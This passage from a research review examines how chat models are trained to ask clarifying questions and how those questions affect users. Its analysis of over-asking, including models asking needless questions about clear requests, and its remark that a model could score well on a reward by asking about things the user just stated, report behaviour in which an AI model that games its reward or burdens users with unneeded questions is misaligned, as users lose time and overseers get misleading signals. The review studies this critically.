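The first is the share of questions that the task description doesn't already answer. The second is the share that aren't generic or near-copies of other questions, including questions the model asked about other tasks. The third is the share the user could answer, which the researchers judge by checking whether the original, complete description contains the answer. The fourth weights each question by how much that kind of information helps the agent.

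The first two checks come before the third score because the model could otherwise do well on that score by asking about things the user had just said, which are easy to answer. If at least half the questions fail the first check, or at least half fail the second, the whole set gets a reward of zero.

The researchers set the weights by removing different kinds of information from real bug reports and estimating how much each removal reduced the agent's success. Error messages got the highest weight, 0.34, and links to outside material the lowest, 0.065. The researchers treat the ranking as only a trend because the estimates are uncertain. Their table lists error information as missing from 65% of the vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but they swap these figures in their text, so it is unclear which information people most often leave out.

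They tested the model on 250 tasks with information removed.

| Who asks the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share the user could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, complete description | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI, which has only 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-5, solving three more tasks, and asked 41% fewer questions. Most of the improvement seems to come from asking about the right things. Questions about errors made up 26% of CLARITI's total and 10% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked nothing.

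Users still had no useful answer to more than 60% of CLARITI's questions. The four scores are also an imperfect guide to success. When the researchers left out the answerability score, the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, even though the share of answerable questions fell by just three percentage points. A version that had only learned from examples asked a slightly higher share of answerable questions than CLARITI (38.2%), but the agent solved only 24.2% of tasks with it.

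### What stops a model from asking too much

None of CLARITI's four scores directly rewards asking fewer questions. They are shares and averages, so six good questions earn as much as three. Every training task was also missing information, so the model had no practice with complete requests. Penalties for redundant questions discourage only one kind of over-asking, where the user has already given the answer. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a model to ask questions before a long research task, similarly penalises questions that repeat earlier ones, stray from the subject or restate the request. A question about heading styles for a leaving speech could pass both methods' repetition checks and still not be worth asking.

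Zhang and colleagues' tie-break goes further by requiring a question to help at least one user. But it gives almost no weight to the user's time, which amounts to setting $c$ in the cost rule barely above zero. If a direct answer serves 98 users in 100 and a question serves all 100, the tie-break favors the question, and 98 users have to answer a question they didn't need. The simulated users make this worse because each accepted answer counts as one user, however rare that meaning is.

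A developer could correct this by weighting users by how common each meaning is and subtracting a penalty for the effort of answering the question. In the "Annie" example, the good question raises the share of satisfied users from one third to two thirds, so it should be preferred only if the penalty is less than a third of the value of a right answer.

*CollabLLM* penalizes the model for the tokens it uses. The model has to write the leaving speech sooner or later, so a one-line question adds very little to the penalty. A penalty for each question would be closer to what users object to. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) shows the difference this can make in a task where the model has to work out which object a user means. A chat model without special training got 78.2% of answers right, while a method that never asked got 79.2%. On a score that penalized each question, the chat model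 got 0.486 and the other method got 0.584. Most of the chat model's questions were offers to add an item to the shopping cart or help with something else.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model with different penalties for asking and tells it which penalty applies. One model could then ask freely for a patient user and rarely for a hurried one, if someone supplies the right penalty for each.

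Li and colleagues give their model a fixed reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtract 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. The model gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly. The table shows how often models with different training asked. The first two rows are from questions about reading passages and the rest are from questions about financial tables, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

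| Model | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *CollabLLM* training | 53% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to choose | 33% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B, steerable training | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues' training | 87% | 26% |

Li and colleagues' model is the best at telling the two kinds of request apart, but only 16% of the requests in its dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, the model would ask roughly 140 questions about ambiguous requests and 218 about clear ones, so three in five of its questions would be needless. One possible reason it asks so many is that the reward for information can reach 0.6, twice the penalty for a needless question, though the training procedure rescales the two before combining them.

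Training against a user who loses patience seems a more natural remedy. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tried this with requests for images in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed details from a full description, had a model ask about what was missing, and rewarded it for the share of details it recovered. One simulated user answered every question, while the other could stop at any point and grew more likely to as the conversation went on.

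Training with the impatient user gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users. In those tests, the model trained that way recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with the patient user. The training set-up may explain this. The model kept asking until it had asked one question per missing detail or the user stopped, so it never practised deciding that it had asked enough. When the user stopped early, the model also missed only the details it hadn't asked about yet.

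Both models also got more from each reply by asking questions that were 22 to 37 words longer than the original model's. Limiting the number of questions can therefore leave the user with more to read, so a penalty on questions should probably count words as well.

The most promising approach is to penalize each question and include plenty of clear requests in the training data. Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training already does the latter, because it treats asking as the rejected response whenever a request is clear. Developers would still have to choose the size of the penalty and measure how often the model asks needless questions when clear requests are as common as they are in real use.

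### Simulated users who always reply

Nearly all these methods train with simulated users, because a model needs thousands of practice conversations. The simulated user typically has a precise goal, interprets every question correctly and replies at once. Real users may not have decided on a tone, may misread the question or may close the window instead of answering. Because the simulated user always replies, training makes questions look more useful than they are with real users.

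Zhang and colleagues' results contain a likely example. Even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clear up, models that always asked scored 12 to 15 points higher than models that answered directly. The researchers see this as a further benefit of asking, but their simulated user is shown the right answer when it writes its reply. Although they discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply can still narrow down the possibilities in a way that a person who doesn't know the answer couldn't.

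Simulated users can also reveal too little. M R and colleagues instructed theirs never to volunteer a detail the model hadn't asked about. When asked about the tone of a speech, a real user might reply "gentle, she's just been made redundant", which answers two questions at once. A model trained with users who never do this may learn to ask for every detail separately.

Some simulator errors favour answering over asking. As the earlier comparisons with people showed, simulated users can be better than real ones at noticing and correcting a wrong guess, which makes guessing look safer than it is. The overall bias could therefore favour either asking or answering, depending on how the researchers built the simulator.

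Kong and colleagues also tested their model with a different simulator, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the user. The model's scores stayed about the same on one set of tests and rose on the other two, from 0.480 to 0.502 and from 0.173 to 0.215, so it hadn't simply learned the habits of one simulator. This is only a partial check, because both simulators reply promptly and keep answering, while real users may not.

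Tests with people are more convincing. In M R and colleagues' study, 76 participants each tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they matched the picture better, answered fewer questions and finished sooner. Skills learned from simulated users can therefore carry over to people. However, the participants could see the picture, so they could answer almost anything, as a simulated user can, and they had been offered a bonus for doing well. The study shows that people benefited from better questions, but because the model asked a question every turn until they stopped it, the study didn't test whether the model could tell when not to ask.

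### Use in deployed chat models

Google researchers worked on Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training and Microsoft researchers worked on *CollabLLM*, but both groups experimented by training small open models. Anthropic has said that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but did not explain how in that statement. It could be using a similar method, or just training Claude on example conversations in which the model asks at the right moment.

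## What clarifying questions do to users

People who answer a chat model's questions tend to be happier with its response, and they also check it less. Ratings at the end of a conversation can therefore make the questions look more useful than they were. Labellers who see only the question may judge it less useful than it is.

### Checking less after answering

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, gave 180 people three decisions each from a set of six, which included choosing a smart lock, finding an apartment and planning a trip to New York. Half the participants got the assistant's answer straight away, while the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

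Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose between fitting it themselves and paying someone to do it. The researchers wrote the answers in advance with a model's help. Each participant saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. A flawed answer might respect a participant's wish to fit the lock themselves but recommend a lock whose mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive.

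| Average result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the answer (0–100) | 61 | 68 |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
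| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant but moderate in size. Reading time fell by about half a standard deviation, and overall acceptance rose from 46% to 60%, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ reliably between the groups. Participants pointed out the broken requirement in 38% of wrong answers when the assistant asked no questions and 30% when it did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

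Acceptance rose by about as much for wrong answers as for correct ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept whatever answer came next. Some of this increase was reasonable, because after questions, two of the three parts matched preferences the participant had just stated, whereas without questions the researchers picked the options at random. Participants asked for changes because of taste in 19% of cases without questions and 11% with them.

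The extra acceptance of wrong answers came almost entirely from mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in those parts and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere, which is close to the 39% they accepted when the assistant asked no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled, or that people see their own choice in the text and read no further. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, a model might ask whether a user wants one long story or several short ones in a leaving speech, then write one long story, and the user might not notice that the speech runs to five minutes instead of the two minutes they asked for.

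Asking can still leave users with fewer wrong answers, but on these figures it would have to reduce the share of answers that are wrong by more than a quarter, because $0.39/0.52 = 0.75$. Asking why the boss is leaving could easily do that if most bad drafts give the wrong reason, though it wouldn't prevent a speech from being too long.

The experiment probably overstates some of this. Reading time excluded the time participants spent on the questions. They were already thinking about the options then, so they may have read faster because the material was familiar. They also weren't spending their own money. On the other hand, the mistakes were relatively noticeable. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

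### Questions people can skip

People using web search can ignore a clarifying question. Microsoft's Bing sometimes puts one, with clickable answers, above its results. *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* (Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues, 2024) describes engagement with these questions as low. The paper reports that in one set of Bing data, only about 17% of the pairings of a search and a question got any positive engagement. Each pairing could appear many times, so this figure doesn't measure how often a person who saw a question clicked on it.

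*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) covers 74.6 million appearances of Bing's clarifying questions. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about…?" People clicked about half as often when their search had several distinct meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. The researchers' explanation is that one meaning usually dominates and the top results already cover it, so people go straight to those results. This gives some support for attempting an answer first, at least when the likeliest guess is right for most people.

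In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues varied the quality of the questions in a smaller experiment with 89 people. For someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question asked which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Participants clicked on an answer about 63% of the time for good questions, 66% for middling ones and 26% for poor ones. These rates are likely much higher than Bing's, probably because the participants were paid to search.

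Average satisfaction was 3.33 out of 5 both without questions and when one good question followed another, but 2.97 when one poor question followed another. Good questions therefore avoided the harm without raising satisfaction. In a related study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), good questions did improve both satisfaction and search performance. The study also found that middling questions were harmful as well as poor ones, and that people might do better with no question at all.

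These results apply best to a chat model that writes a draft and puts a question underneath. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that people looking at a page of search results can skip the question, whereas a spoken assistant has to choose between asking and answering. A chat model that replies with five questions without drafting the speech is like the spoken assistant, so if the questions are poor, the user has nothing else to use.

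### Trouble in real conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often people run into trouble because they said too little. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 249,834 conversations from Claude's website in April and May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed or blocked the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations.

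Users' vague requests alone caused the friction in 18.8% of the conversations that had any. In another 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. Together these are about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6% of the conversations that had any, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted.

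In about half of the conversations where something went wrong, users tried to fix it directly, by supplying what was missing or correcting the misunderstanding. This was the most common response, and 62% of these attempts ended productively. Users who asked the model a question to locate the misunderstanding did slightly better, at 67%. Some more specific tactics did better still, including challenging the model's reasoning (82%) and correcting a factual error (77%). Rephrasing the same request was less successful.

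Users answer a clarifying question by supplying the missing detail, so some of these repairs might have happened earlier if Claude had asked. But the study doesn't report how often Claude asked. Shao and colleagues also counted "clarification loops" as friction, so a conversation in which Claude asked a sensible question and got a useful reply could have been counted in the 49.7%. The success rates also don't show that one tactic works better than another, because people may correct an error when they know the answer and reword the request when they don't know what went wrong.

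The percentages are also rough because Claude did the labelling, and the researchers never saw the conversations, to protect privacy. They had tuned each labelling instruction until Claude's labels matched their own, but on only ten public conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some instructions worked on public conversations but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic supplied the data and checked the findings for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy, but had no other say in them.

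### What raters prefer, what users like and what serves them

Suppose a model asks two thoughtful questions about the boss and then writes the five-minute speech. A labeller comparing the questions with an immediate draft would probably choose the draft. The user, who enjoyed being asked and recognises the story, gives the conversation the top rating. At the party, the speech overruns and the boss's colleagues start looking at their phones. The labeller undervalued the questions and the user overvalued the result, both without taking into account how the speech went at the party.

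Double-turn labels, which people give after seeing the final answer, are meant to stop labellers undervaluing questions. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that these labels could overvalue them instead if they record how satisfied people are. Their two groups saw equal numbers of broken requirements, yet the group that answered questions was more satisfied. Based on the reported averages and spreads, a randomly chosen person from that group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time. If a developer trained on a 57% preference for asking, with the weak penalty used in the earlier examples ($\beta = 0.1$), a model that initially asked 20% of the time would end up asking about 80% of the time.

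That calculation is only an illustration, because part of the extra satisfaction was deserved (the answers fitted people's preferences better) and the experiment compared different people rather than asking anyone to choose. But it shows that a modest feeling of being understood could have a large effect on training. That feeling may also explain some of the rise in satisfaction in the CollabLLM study.

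The same users' ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction can differ. In Zou, Sun and colleagues' search experiment, people rated their experience as helpful in 65% of sessions where one good question followed another and in 25% of sessions without questions, but average satisfaction was the same in both. A developer would therefore see a benefit from good questions when training on helpfulness but not when training on satisfaction.

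Checking the finished work against what the user asked for avoids much of this. Simulated double-turn labelling already does this for factual questions. For a speech, a checker could at least confirm the length, the names and the reason for leaving. The check wouldn't show whether the jokes worked, so a developer would also need to ask some users again after the party.

People's ratings can change a good deal over that time. Anthropic found that when a conversation might weaken users' own judgement, they tended to rate it favourably in the moment, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the advice. The finding comes mostly from conversations about personal and emotional decisions and isn't about clarifying questions, but it shows why a rating collected as soon as the answer appears can be a poor guide to how well the answer served someone.

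### Who bears the cost

Wrong guesses will often affect people whose circumstances or tastes are unusual. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that inferring what people want introduces systematic biases, which asking can reduce. If most leaving speeches are for retirements, a chat model that always assumes retirement will keep writing the wrong speech for people whose boss was made redundant.

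Vishwarupe, Jirotka and Shadbolt (2026) interviewed 16 people who design and build systems based on language models. Their paper, *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, describes a common arrangement in which the user has to work out what the model misunderstood, reconstruct its assumptions and repeatedly correct it. A clarifying question moves some of that work to the start, where it may be easier, but the user still does it.

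Novices may not be able to answer clarifying questions. In an online shopping study, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people read a product's description and then answered yes-or-no questions so that a program could find the product. They answered wrongly 12–17% of the time and were unsure roughly 10% of the time, although they had just read the description. When the program used their actual answers instead of corrected ones, the average number of questions they answered per product rose from 11 to 21, and the share who said they had stopped because they were tired of answering rose from 14% to 34%.

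A user's wrong answer to a clarifying question can be worse than no answer, because the model will treat it as something the user wants. Someone building their first website might pick a type of database at random and then get a design built around it. Zheng and colleagues' questions made this less likely by giving a benefit and a drawback for each option, such as a quieter hotel with a longer walk. Only 17% of participants agreed that answering took extra effort. The researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions for each part, so questions in ordinary use may be harder to answer.

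Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues warn in *Let Me Clarify* (2026) that too much guidance can steer people towards particular aspects of what they want. A user given a fixed choice between a funny speech and a moving one may never mention that the boss hates speeches. They also note that a description can be ambiguous to one person and clear to another, which is one reason experts may find questions slow. An accountant who asks for "the usual year-end adjustments" may resent having to explain them, and could correct a draft faster than answer five questions. But some experienced developers prefer to be interviewed, so a model can't decide whether to ask based on expertise alone.

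Some questions also ask for information that people would rather keep private. Someone who wants a letter requesting two weeks off work may be having medical treatment. If the model asks why they need the time, they have to disclose it, lie or decline, although "for personal reasons" would be enough for the letter. This could come up often, since people bring a lot of sensitive work to chat models. Shao and colleagues classed about 24% of conversations about legal and financial matters as high-stakes. None of these studies measured how often a question puts people off because it is too personal. When the work doesn't depend on the private detail, the model can leave a blank for the user to fill in after copying the text out of the chat.
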